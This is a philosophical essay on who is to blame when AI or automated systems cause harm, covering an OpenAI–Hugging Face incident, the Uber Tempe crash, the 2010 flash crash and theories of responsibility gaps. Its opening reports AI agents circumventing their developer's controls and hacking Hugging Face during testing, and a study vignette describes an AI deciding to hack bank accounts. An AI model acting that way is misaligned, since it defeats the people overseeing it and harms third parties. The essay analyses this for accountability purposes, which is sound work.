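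In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer sixteen questions, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said it was reckless of OpenAI to keep testing after it detected the behaviour. No findings seem to have come out since. The European Commission also requested information. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission had found no breach of the EU's AI law, and that experts doubt the law covers tests done before a model is released.

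OpenAI has accepted that its models carried out the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as circumventing the company's controls and acting against the goals of their assigned tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) as of security. Both are failures in OpenAI's own work, so the conclusion is a kind of admission, though it leaves open whether anyone was at fault.

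On 16 November California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, but no individuals. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing, though IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean eighty successful attacks. California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to remedy the danger, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court has yet tested the allegations, and a ruling against OpenAI would establish legal liability but not moral blame.

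OpenAI's spokesperson said in a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". This may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it is a weak defence against blame. OpenAI could have foreseen a danger that every major lab has identified, unless the labs identified it only after the attack.

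### One company and a limited harm

In the grid case no company controlled enough of the agents to prevent the blackout, but OpenAI ran every agent in the attack. It could have studied them together without a competitor's cooperation, and it could have stopped them all. This makes it much easier to decide where to look for fault, even if we cannot yet say which people were at fault. Whether a company can deserve blame is a separate question. If the 700 agents on the board had belonged to a dozen companies, with a few dozen each, the case would have been a much harder test of the argument.

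The harm was also far from catastrophic. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared linked to tests of this kind, and reported no effect on other customers' models or data. Lyreskog and colleagues' argument depends on our finding it hard to accept that no one is responsible. For a break-in on this scale, some people might accept that, or be satisfied if OpenAI paid for the damage and fixed its systems, though they would find it much harder if the agents had shut down a hospital.

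## Blaming one person

Suppose that after the blackout in the grid case, a prosecutor charges one of the three operators with causing the deaths. Nothing distinguishes him from the other two, who knew as much as he did and contributed equally to the deaths, so he could fairly ask why he alone was charged.

He could also complain that the blame is too great for anyone in his position. Devitt (2022), who writes about soldiers working with AI, holds that people are blameworthy only if they understand the situation, can intervene, and decide for themselves. The operator did not understand the danger, and once the signal arrived he could not have prevented the blackout. He might still be at fault for something earlier, such as not returning another company's call. But that fault is small compared with the enormous harm of the deaths, and how many people died depended on who needed electricity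 that night, not on how careless he was.

### Reasons to blame someone anyway

The threat of prison can make people careful. Devitt's chapter opens with a remark by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum that accountability can motivate better practices and so lead to more reliable computer systems. A company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but few people think of a prison sentence that way. However, the threat only improves decisions that the threatened person makes. An operator who fears prison will watch her screen more closely, but she can't redesign the system, and the people who can may worry less if they expect her to take the blame. Convicting an innocent operator would also frighten the others just as much if they thought she was guilty, so deterrence gives us a reason to punish people who are at fault but no way to identify them.

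Victims also want someone to answer to them. A widow may want someone who helped cause her husband's death to tell her why he died, and a company's written statement may not seem like an answer. But an operator can answer only for her own decisions. She can explain why she was looking away, but not why her employer thought one operator was enough.

The best reason to blame a particular person is that they did something wrong. Suppose one of the grid operators saw four agents disconnect together a month before the blackout, and deleted the record to protect his bonus. We would still blame him, even though the blackout was an emergent failure. A guilty person can try to avoid blame by citing the complexity of the system, much as companies can by citing human error.

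### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. Elish compares her to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that blaming the operator protects the technology at her expense.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and gave much less space to the fact that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

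Elish traces part of the problem to the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. But people are bad at taking over suddenly, and long periods of automated flight dull their attention and skills. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot is still not at fault under the rules, so only the pilot is left to blame.

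This is why Elish says that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. Scapegoating puts on one person the blame that belongs to many, usually to protect the rest. A moral crumple zone can arise without anyone intending it, because of how engineers and regulators divided the work between people and machines. Devitt expects something similar in war, where society may punish the operators of AI systems while those who built and deployed them go unpunished.

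The operator isn't always blamed. In the mid-1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses after its screen had shown the technicians that no dose was delivered. Investigators traced the error to the software, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish thinks the technicians escaped blame partly because the press learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry. By contrast, the press blamed human error within two weeks of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because their instruments gave misleading readings of the water level.

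Elish defines a moral crumple zone as a case of *misattributed* responsibility, so to show that a case qualifies, we have to know how much blame the operator deserved. Elish doesn't offer a way to measure that. She admits that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover from the stall, so an operator can deserve some of the blame and still take too much of it.

### The safety operator in Tempe

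On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. One employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Video showed the operator looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

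Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, and had designed its own system to rely on the operator in an emergency. Fortune (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary finding that the system "is not designed to alert the operator". The operator therefore had to notice the danger herself, after the car had been driving itself for about nineteen minutes.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to guard against their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. By law the NTSB does not assign blame, so we should not read "probable cause" as a finding of guilt. Its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain"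 of decisions by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

The legal consequences were less evenly spread. Within days the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and in March 2019 prosecutors announced that the company was not criminally liable. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

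She was at fault. Her job was to watch the road, and the NTSB found that if she had been doing so, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also calls long lapses of attention a typical effect of automation complacency. This partly excuses her, since Uber should have expected such lapses. But she kept looking at her phone, so it excuses her less than it would if her mind had only wandered.

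However, Herzberg's death also depended on the software, the lack of automatic emergency braking and the decision to put only one person in the car, none of which the operator chose. The change of charge from homicide to endangerment happens to fit this. Homicide means causing a death, whereas endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a serious risk, which the operator would have done even if Herzberg had lived. Both sides may have agreed to the plea bargain simply to avoid a trial, but endangerment still seems a fairer description of what she did.

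### The trader and the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices had already fallen about 4 per cent when they dropped another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published an explanation that September. An investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed an index of large companies. The fund set it to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then rapidly traded them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

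The flash crash was an emergent failure, much like the one the two shopkeepers' pricing programs caused. The regulators' staff did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked alone from his parents' house in west London.

British police arrested Sarao in April 2015 at the request of the United States. American prosecutors charged him with 22 counts of fraud, price manipulation and "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. They alleged that he had used a program to place large, misleading sell orders on the day of the crash, and that these had contributed to it. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and agreed to give up about $12.9 million. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in addition to the four months he had already spent in jail. Prosecutors had not asked for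 more prison time, partly because he had helped them so much.

The press called Sarao the "flash crash trader", but the authorities claimed only that he had contributed to the crash, and even that is doubtful. According to the regulators' own complaint, he switched his program off a few minutes before the market reached its lowest point. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that he could not have foreseen it. They found the data consistent with the original explanation, and their simulation produced a similar crash without any spoofing. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found from transaction records that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. This also suggests that the crash came from programs doing what they normally did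 under unusual selling pressure. Sarao's orders could still have made a fragile market slightly more fragile.

Sarao's own fault is much clearer. He deceived other traders for years to make money, and he would have been just as guilty of that if the market had stayed calm on 6 May. Congress did not make spoofing a specific crime until July 2010, so his spoofing conviction cannot cover anything he did on the day of the crash.

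Sarao comes close to being a scapegoat, at least in the newspapers, but he was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because nobody had employed him to supervise the system that failed. A scapegoat doesn't have to be innocent, and it was probably easier to blame Sarao for the crash because he had been cheating. Nobody prosecuted the managers of the fund, who apparently broke no law, although their sale probably did far more to cause the crash than his trading did.

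### Whom people blame in experiments

Two sets of experiments help show whether people tend to blame the nearest human. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to imagine that a car had killed a pedestrian while a person and a computer shared the driving, with one in charge and the other supposed to correct mistakes. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each was to blame and how much each had caused the death. When only one had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether person or computer. When both had, as in Tempe, they blamed the person more. In the first study, with 786 participants, ratings for the person were 16.9 points higher.

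The gap varied between studies, from 10.7 points when 375 people read a realistic newspaper article about the crash to only 2.6 points when the researchers repeated that study with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, who gave both the person and the machine high ratings. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient towards car manufacturers, and suggest that legislators set the safety standards instead. A gap of 2.6 points is not a very strong reason to do that, though there may be good ones. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports the more striking result that participants put some blame even on passengers in fully automated cars, who had no control.

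*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses stories about an AI system closer to today's agents. In most of them, a man called Henry Brown gives the AI an instruction, and it hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In others, the AI gives the instruction and Brown does the hacking. About 50 to 80 people from Britain and the United States read each version. Their average blame ratings, again from 0 to 100, were as follows.

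| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown asks for money; the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| Brown orders the hack; the AI carries it out | 87 | 47 | – |
| The AI asks for money; Brown decides to hack | 94 | 26 | – |
| The AI orders the hack; Brown carries it out | 87 | 57 | – |
| Brown asks for money; the AI decides to hack; the developer had skipped safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

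The gap in blame between Brown and the AI was about medium when the AI decided to hack and large when Brown ordered it to. The effect sizes, which divide the average gap by how much it varied between participants, were 0.48 and 0.96, and researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people for these stories but analysing 162, though an error of that size could hardly explain the results.

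The studies' findings are fairly consistent. Participants blamed whoever chose the wrong act, and if a person and a machine had both done something wrong, they blamed the person more. Brown's rating fell from 50 to 36 when the story included a careless developer, even though in that version he had also gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. This suggests that people blame the user less when they know someone less directly involved was also at fault. But the evidence is weak, because the two figures come from separate experiments and the difference is barely statistically significant.

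Carro and Lagnado stress that they are describing how people judge, not how they should. If present AI systems are not moral agents, a participant who gave the AI 74 points of blame was either mistaken or blaming somebody else. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may blame a machine as a stand-in for the company behind it, since their participants gave cars and car companies similar ratings. Participants also rated everyone separately, so they never had to choose a single culprit, and they generally blamed more than one.

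### A person's fault and the whole harm

When a man deliberately shoots his neighbour, blaming him for what he did is much the same as blaming him for the death. But when the harm also depends on what many other people did, we can blame someone for her own fault, meaning what she did given what she knew or should have known, without blaming her for the whole catastrophe.

One way to separate the two is to keep the person's conduct fixed and imagine that everyone else had done their job. If Uber's car had braked in time, the operator would still have been looking at her phone and would still have deserved some blame for it, but prosecutors would not have charged her with homicide.

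Philosophers disagree about whether she deserves more blame because Herzberg died, a question known as the problem of moral luck. Another operator might have looked at her phone just as much on an empty road and hit no one. Some would blame both equally, because only luck separates them. Others would say that killing someone is worse than risking it, even if luck made the difference. Even if Herzberg's death adds to the operator's blame, it doesn't make her responsible for Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo's emergency brakes.

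Lyreskog and colleagues claim that it is unsavoury to blame an individual. This is convincing if the individual is blamed for the whole catastrophe, but much less so if the grid operator who deleted the record is blamed just for deleting it. He deserves that blame, and denying it would be unfair to his colleagues. But even serious blame for deleting a record may be much less than the deaths seem to warrant. And in the grid case as first described, nobody deleted anything, so perhaps no individual was at fault.

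## Accepting that no one is responsible

Suppose the inquiry into the blackout in the grid case finds no deleted records or ignored warnings. Suppose also that each company tested its agents as carefully as anyone could reasonably expect, and none had particular reason to ask what the others' agents would do. The inquiry might then conclude that nobody is to blame for the deaths. Lyreskog and colleagues expect us to find this hard to accept, but some philosophers have argued that in a growing number of cases involving machines, no other conclusion will be fairer.

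### Machines that learn

Matthias set out the original version of the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with ordinary objects. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The user learns what to expect from the instructions, which everyone knows in the case of a candle, and so takes over control from the manufacturer.

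1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. This means that she knows the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they work, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control everything they do.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of the things these machines do.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors, and the programmer cannot remove them all beforehand. Matthias thinks we cannot do without such machines, so morality and the law will have to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

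The first premise is the contested one. Even Matthias grants, in a footnote, that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling this type of lift if it did not properly advertise the dangers. Although the manufacturer could not control what the lift did that morning, it did control what it sold and what it told the buyer.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) makes the same point with a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not steer at the time, but he knew he might have a seizure and chose to drive anyway, so he is still responsible. This is convincing, but the chapter also says that people who take a risk accept responsibility for it, which goes too far if it means they are to blame. Every driver knows she might hit a cyclist, yet we do not blame a careful driver who hits one because her new tyre bursts.

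The chapter also accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm. A driver who has his first seizure at the wheel, without warning, is not to blame. So the dispute is more about what people knew or should have known when they deployed the machine than about control.

In the grid case, the blackout could surprise everyone even if the agents didn't learn and only followed fixed rules, as the two shopkeepers' pricing programs do.

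### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but not one that justifies killing them. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that there may be nobody to try:

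1. It is wrong to use a type of weapon if we typically cannot hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot fairly blame the programmers if they warned that the weapon might choose the wrong targets, or if it has learned to make choices they could not predict.
3. We cannot fairly blame the commanding officer, because his orders influence what the weapon does but do not determine it.
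4. We cannot blame the weapon, because blame makes sense only for something we could punish, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

The third step, that the officer is not responsible, is the hardest to accept. Armed forces prefer to hold the officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow replies that a weapon that picks its own targets differs from an inaccurate one, and compares it to a child soldier. A child can make decisions that his commander does not control, but he is too young to be blamed for them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, because most of us would blame an officer who armed a child who then killed civilians. But arming a child is already a serious wrong to the child, so our anger at that officer is weak evidence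 that an officer who uses a machine is to blame.

Sparrow finds it so objectionable for no one to be responsible that he would rather ban the weapons. This creates a difficulty for him, because if using them is wrong, we can blame an officer who knows this and uses one anyway. Sparrow could answer that blaming the officer for using the weapon is much less than blaming him for the massacre. He also accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths. So even on his view, one blackout with nobody to blame might be tolerable, though a kind of grid that regularly produced such blackouts would not be.

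### Responsibility for delegating

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) accepts that people sometimes lack control and knowledge when a machine does harm, but denies that this leaves a responsibility gap. In one of her examples, a care home uses robots to help residents stand up, and the developers have worked with physical therapists to make the robots safe. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

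Porter traces responsibility back to the people who delegated the task to the robot, including both the staff who used it and those who designed and approved it for this purpose. The injury is attributable to them, meaning it gives others a basis for judging them morally. They are also to blame if they were negligent, if they ignored moral values when they weighed the risk, or if the robot's purpose did not justify the risk.

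This distinction is useful, but it seems to allow for harms that nobody is to blame for. If everyone was careful and the risk was worth taking to help residents stand, then Tom's injury is attributable to several people who did nothing wrong. The blackout might be similar. We can trace each disconnection to the company that deployed the agent, and so trace the blackout to all three companies, without showing that any of them was at fault.

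Gong (2025) proposes a simpler rule that, when no one seems responsible, we should assign responsibility primarily to people who voluntarily did what made the situation uncontrolled and expected to benefit from it. The electricity companies would probably qualify. But someone can give up control in the hope of profit and still take every reasonable precaution, so the rule seems better for deciding who should pay than whom to blame.

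### What we would lose

Sparrow thinks that the relatives of people killed in war deserve to know who is responsible and what their reasons were. He says that killing enemies without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. This argument is strong when a person or machine has decided to kill. It is weaker for the blackout, because nobody decided that anyone should die, so there are no reasons for the killing to give the relatives.

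The relatives deserve to know how the deaths happened, and an inquiry can find that out without blaming anyone. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that we can show respect for the dead in other ways, such as holding a funeral. A funeral can show that a man's life mattered, but his widow would still not know why he died. She may also want an apology, and it is less clear that someone who did nothing wrong can sincerely apologize.

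Blame may also prevent harm by giving companies a reason to look for dangers beforehand. The chapter points out that a programmer can often correct a faulty system without anybody being punished. On the grid, engineers could make the agents disconnect a few at a time, but they would be making that change after people had died.

The threat of blame is one way to make electricity companies investigate their neighbours' agents, and strict liability is another. Under strict liability, someone must pay for a harm even if she took care. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), suggests that strict liability could help to compensate the victims of robots. The prospect of paying would also give a company a reason to investigate, whether or not anyone would think it guilty after a blackout.

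Danaher is more interested in a loss that money doesn't make up for. People who suffer a harm tend to look for a guilty person and want the punishment to be proportionate to the guilt. Experiments suggest that people will punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish. Robots are unlikely to deserve punishment, and Danaher thinks their makers often won't either, because he takes retribution to require at least gross negligence. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

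He also replies on behalf of those who believe in retribution, and his reply seems right. If nobody deserves punishment, then no one has escaped a punishment they deserved. We do not wrong a widow by refusing to punish an innocent operator, though her wish to see someone punished may be easy to understand.

Even if no one is responsible, people may still punish the operator. Danaher worries about scapegoating, and that companies might make their robots look more human so that people blame the robot instead of the company. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) tries to undermine the intuitions behind the desire for retribution. Even if its argument succeeds, it will not protect an operator from people who still want revenge. To protect her, courts and newspapers would have to say clearly that she was not at fault.

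### Could a gap be a good thing?

*When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) reports that Königs (2022) calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage". For Königs, a gap exists only if a machine's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible for a harm. He also excludes harms caused by carelessness or malice, and he thinks very few cases remain.

He may be right that gaps are rare. Somebody should have dealt with warnings or obvious risks before the Tempe crash and the attack on Hugging Face. But the grid case shows that his definition is narrow, since the companies are excused mainly because they could not foresee how the agents would interact, not because any one agent was especially autonomous. Da Silva describes another hard case, in which several people working on parts of a project in a garage build an AI tool that wrongly diagnoses many patients with cancer. Each person's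 fault may be too small to account for the harm, and the group may be too loosely organised to take the blame as a company would.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Da Silva illustrates the idea with a hospital that can treat only one of two patients. Neither will die or suffer terribly, but one has to go without care. The hospital lets an AI tool decide, and most doctors would accept its recommendation. This spares the staff the choice. According to Da Silva, Danaher holds that delegating such choices can move the burden to those better able to bear it.

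It is hard to see how this reason could apply to a catastrophe. In the hospital, someone must lose whatever anyone does, and a doctor who had to choose might feel guilty for years even if she chose well. Nobody had to die in the blackout, and no operator was spared a painful decision, because none of them knew there was a decision to make. The hospital also knows that it is delegating the choice and can defend its policy to the patient who loses, whereas none of the companies had a policy about blackouts caused by nine agents.

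Da Silva's example of an AI tool that detects lung cancer early does apply here. The tool saves many lives but occasionally gives a false alarm for which nobody is to blame. Refusing to use it just to avoid this responsibility gap would leave far too many people ill. Similarly, agents that disconnect equipment quickly might prevent enough fires and small power cuts to be worth using, even if they might one day cause a harm that is nobody's fault. This argument supports tolerating the gap but doesn't show that the gap is good. It also depends on how likely a blackout is and how many people it would kill, which the companies could not have weighed because they did not know about the danger.

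### The blackout and the earthquake

An earthquake can kill thousands of people without anyone being to blame, and this leaves no responsibility gap. If the blackout surprised everyone as much as an earthquake would, perhaps we should think of it the same way.

People built the grid, connected the agents to it and made money from it, which is probably why "no one" sounds wrong as an answer. But people can make something that fails without being to blame. Matthias mentions a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He thinks that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance.

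It is easier to say that no one is responsible for a lost vehicle than for lost lives. But if engineers built a bridge using the best methods of their time, and it collapsed in a wind because of an effect that nobody yet understood, we would not blame them for the deaths. We would still expect them to find out what happened, help the families, and change the design of their other bridges. If they ignored the collapse and built the next bridge the same way, we would blame them for that.

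Earthquakes can involve blame too. Officials who take bribes to approve weak buildings are to blame when an earthquake brings those buildings down on people, although they did not cause the earthquake. So making the dangerous thing is neither enough nor necessary for blame. In both cases, blame depends on whether someone neglected a duty.

This suggests that our discomfort with holding no one responsible is mostly about duties to prevent harm and to repair it. People who run a grid have such duties because they can change it, whereas nobody can change a fault line. The discomfort may also reflect a reasonable suspicion that somebody was careless, since that often turns out to be true when something people have built kills someone. This is a good reason to hold an inquiry, but not to decide beforehand that it must find a culprit.

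Some philosophers would give our reactions more weight. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), distinguish two views. On one, people are responsible because of facts such as what they knew and controlled, and our resentment is at best a guide to those facts. On the other, which they trace to Peter Strawson, our practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible. They found no author who accepted the second view and believed in responsibility gaps. That makes sense, since on that view widespread anger at the electricity companies might help make them responsible. But defenders of the second view usually add that the anger must be fitting. Anger at the bridge's engineers would probably stop seeming fitting once we learned how careful they had been, and the same may be true of anger at the companies.

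### When someone should fill the gap

Even if nobody is to blame, it may be right to ask somebody to do some of what a guilty person would have to do, such as paying compensation or apologising. Da Silva calls this filling the gap. He thinks we should fill only some gaps, and he proposes six conditions for when we should.

1. The situation threatens more than trivial harm. An AI tool that occasionally overcharges someone a dollar for a film would not qualify.
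2. The gap is unavoidable, or there are good reasons to allow it.
3. Someone is able to address the harm.
4. Addressing it would achieve something that we want responsibility to achieve, such as compensation or an apology.
5. There are reasons to call on a particular person or organisation to do it.
6. There is no other way to achieve the same good.

The blackout clearly meets the first condition, since people died. The second is harder to apply, because the companies could perhaps have avoided the gap by agreeing in advance who would answer for a joint failure. Da Silva's reply to such cases is that once a gap exists, it is in a sense unavoidable, and we still have to decide what to do about it. He admits that the condition then applies less directly. The condition seems more useful for deciding whether to let AI agents run the grid in future.

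Nobody can compensate the dead, but the companies can support their families and explain what happened, so the third condition is at least partly met. The fourth is too, as long as we do not ask for too much. We want a responsible party to compensate, explain and take the blame. But if nobody was at fault, blaming someone would misdescribe what happened and would not fill the gap.

The fifth condition favours the companies over the operators. The companies chose to use the agents, they profit from them and can change them, and they have money. An operator has little to offer the families except sympathy. But these reasons apply equally to all three companies, so we cannot use them to decide which one should act, and each might wait for the others.

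Whether the sixth condition holds depends on what the families need. If a no-fault fund already pays them, the companies need not fill the gap to compensate them. Da Silva notes that such a fund can achieve much the same good without placing a large burden on anyone in particular, and that it makes scapegoating less likely. But only a company can tell the families why it gave its agents the power to disconnect equipment, and promise to test them with its neighbours' agents from now on. The companies should do both even if they were not to blame.

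## Dividing responsibility among many people

Even if we cannot fairly blame one grid operator for all the deaths, several people may each be partly responsible. Suppose a toddler falls into a pond at a party while his parents and the two hosts each assume somebody else is watching him. Most of us would blame all four adults to some degree.

### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, but they define it differently. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) defines it as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that may be morally problematic, and uses climate change as an example. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, van de Poel and his co-authors define it more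 narrowly in a book, as a case where we can reasonably hold the collective responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible. Van Hees's *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design* addresses a more practical version, in which some of the people involved are responsible but gathering the evidence against them would cost too much.

The blackout does not fit van Hees's version, because the difficulty is not a lack of evidence. If Collins is right about diffuse collectives, no collective is responsible for the blackout, so it may not fit the book's definition either. The broad definition fits best, provided the gap is morally problematic.

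*Uncovering the Gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2024) argues that responsibility gaps involving AI are always one of two older problems. If AI systems are responsible moral agents, we should treat them and the people around them as a collective agent. If they are not, we have the problem of many hands, in which many people each contributed something. This seems right about the grid, since we would face the same question if technicians replaced the AI agents. AI does add some new people who contribute, such as whoever chose an agent's training data.

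### Responsibility abundance

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI causes harm, the problem is usually that too many people are responsible. By "responsible" he means answerable, so that others can fairly ask a person to explain and justify what she did. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type.

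Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child through bad luck. Kiener thinks the child's parents are still entitled to an answer from the driver, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have stopped in time. A driver who shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him would be callous. Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when we fail to do what it favours. A father who cannot take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow or, failing that, to apologise.

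If a self-driving car takes the place of the lorry driver, engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, executives and the car's owner may all have contributed to a crash, and all had some obligation to guard against one. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol has written software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable.

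Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman in holding that when each person's act was enough by itself to cause the harm, no one is less responsible because others are responsible too. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, both are fully responsible for the death, though neither is solely responsible. Zimmerman says we should not cut responsibility up "like a pie", because the presence of a second assassin gives the first no excuse.

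The case is less clear when the death required both bullets. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein examines how degrees of causation relate to degrees of responsibility, and Kiener reports that her answer depends on the theory of causation. If causing something means transferring energy to it, an assassin contributes more when his bullet is enough by itself, but if it means making a difference, he contributes more when his bullet is necessary. Kiener objects that Bernstein confuses partly causing a death with causing part of a death, which nobody can do. In his view, people are either answerable or not, and how much they contributed affects only how strong their obligation to answer is, and perhaps whom we should ask first.

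Each electricity company does not quite fit either of these cases, because its three disconnections were neither enough to cause the blackout nor necessary for it. But under the NESS test they did contribute to it, and the company had an obligation to guard against power cuts. So all three companies, their operators and probably the agents' developers have to answer for the blackout.

Kiener thinks this abundance creates its own dilemma, because there will often be too many people to hold everyone responsible, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone could volunteer to answer for what happened, so that no one is unfairly chosen. The number of people seems less of a problem than he claims, at least after a catastrophe, since a public inquiry can question dozens of witnesses and the blackout involves only three companies. Singling out a few is also less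 arbitrary and unjust if we choose them for a reason, such as how much authority they had over the agents.

Singling people out for blame would be much worse, but Kiener's two conditions do not show that anyone deserves blame. He expects critics to say that a gap in blame remains, and replies that once we have a fair practice of answering to one another, it is unclear why we would still need blame, unless we learn from the answers that somebody was at fault. Whether or not he is right, many people could have to answer for the blackout without anyone being to blame for it. Kiener and someone who believes in responsibility gaps would then both be right, because they use "responsible" in different senses.

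### A collision at sea

Porter and colleagues use an invented accident to show how someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship. She sees that it is about to hit another ship, but the connection fails before she can change course. The cargo ship switches to its AI collision-avoidance system. It is raining hard, and salt has built up on the cameras because nobody has maintained them properly. The system fails to recognise the other ship in time. The other ship's crew expect the cargo ship to follow the usual rules and turn away, and by the time they realise that it won't, they cannot avoid the collision, which kills several of them.

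The table summarises how Porter and colleagues treat four of the parties. They also assign legal duties to the communications provider, the camera manufacturer and the company that developed the collision-avoidance system.

| Party | Part in the collision | Duty | Legal liability | Moral responsibility for the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Sent no signal | To steer the ship safely | Possible | None for the missing signal; some if she could have raised an alarm and didn't |
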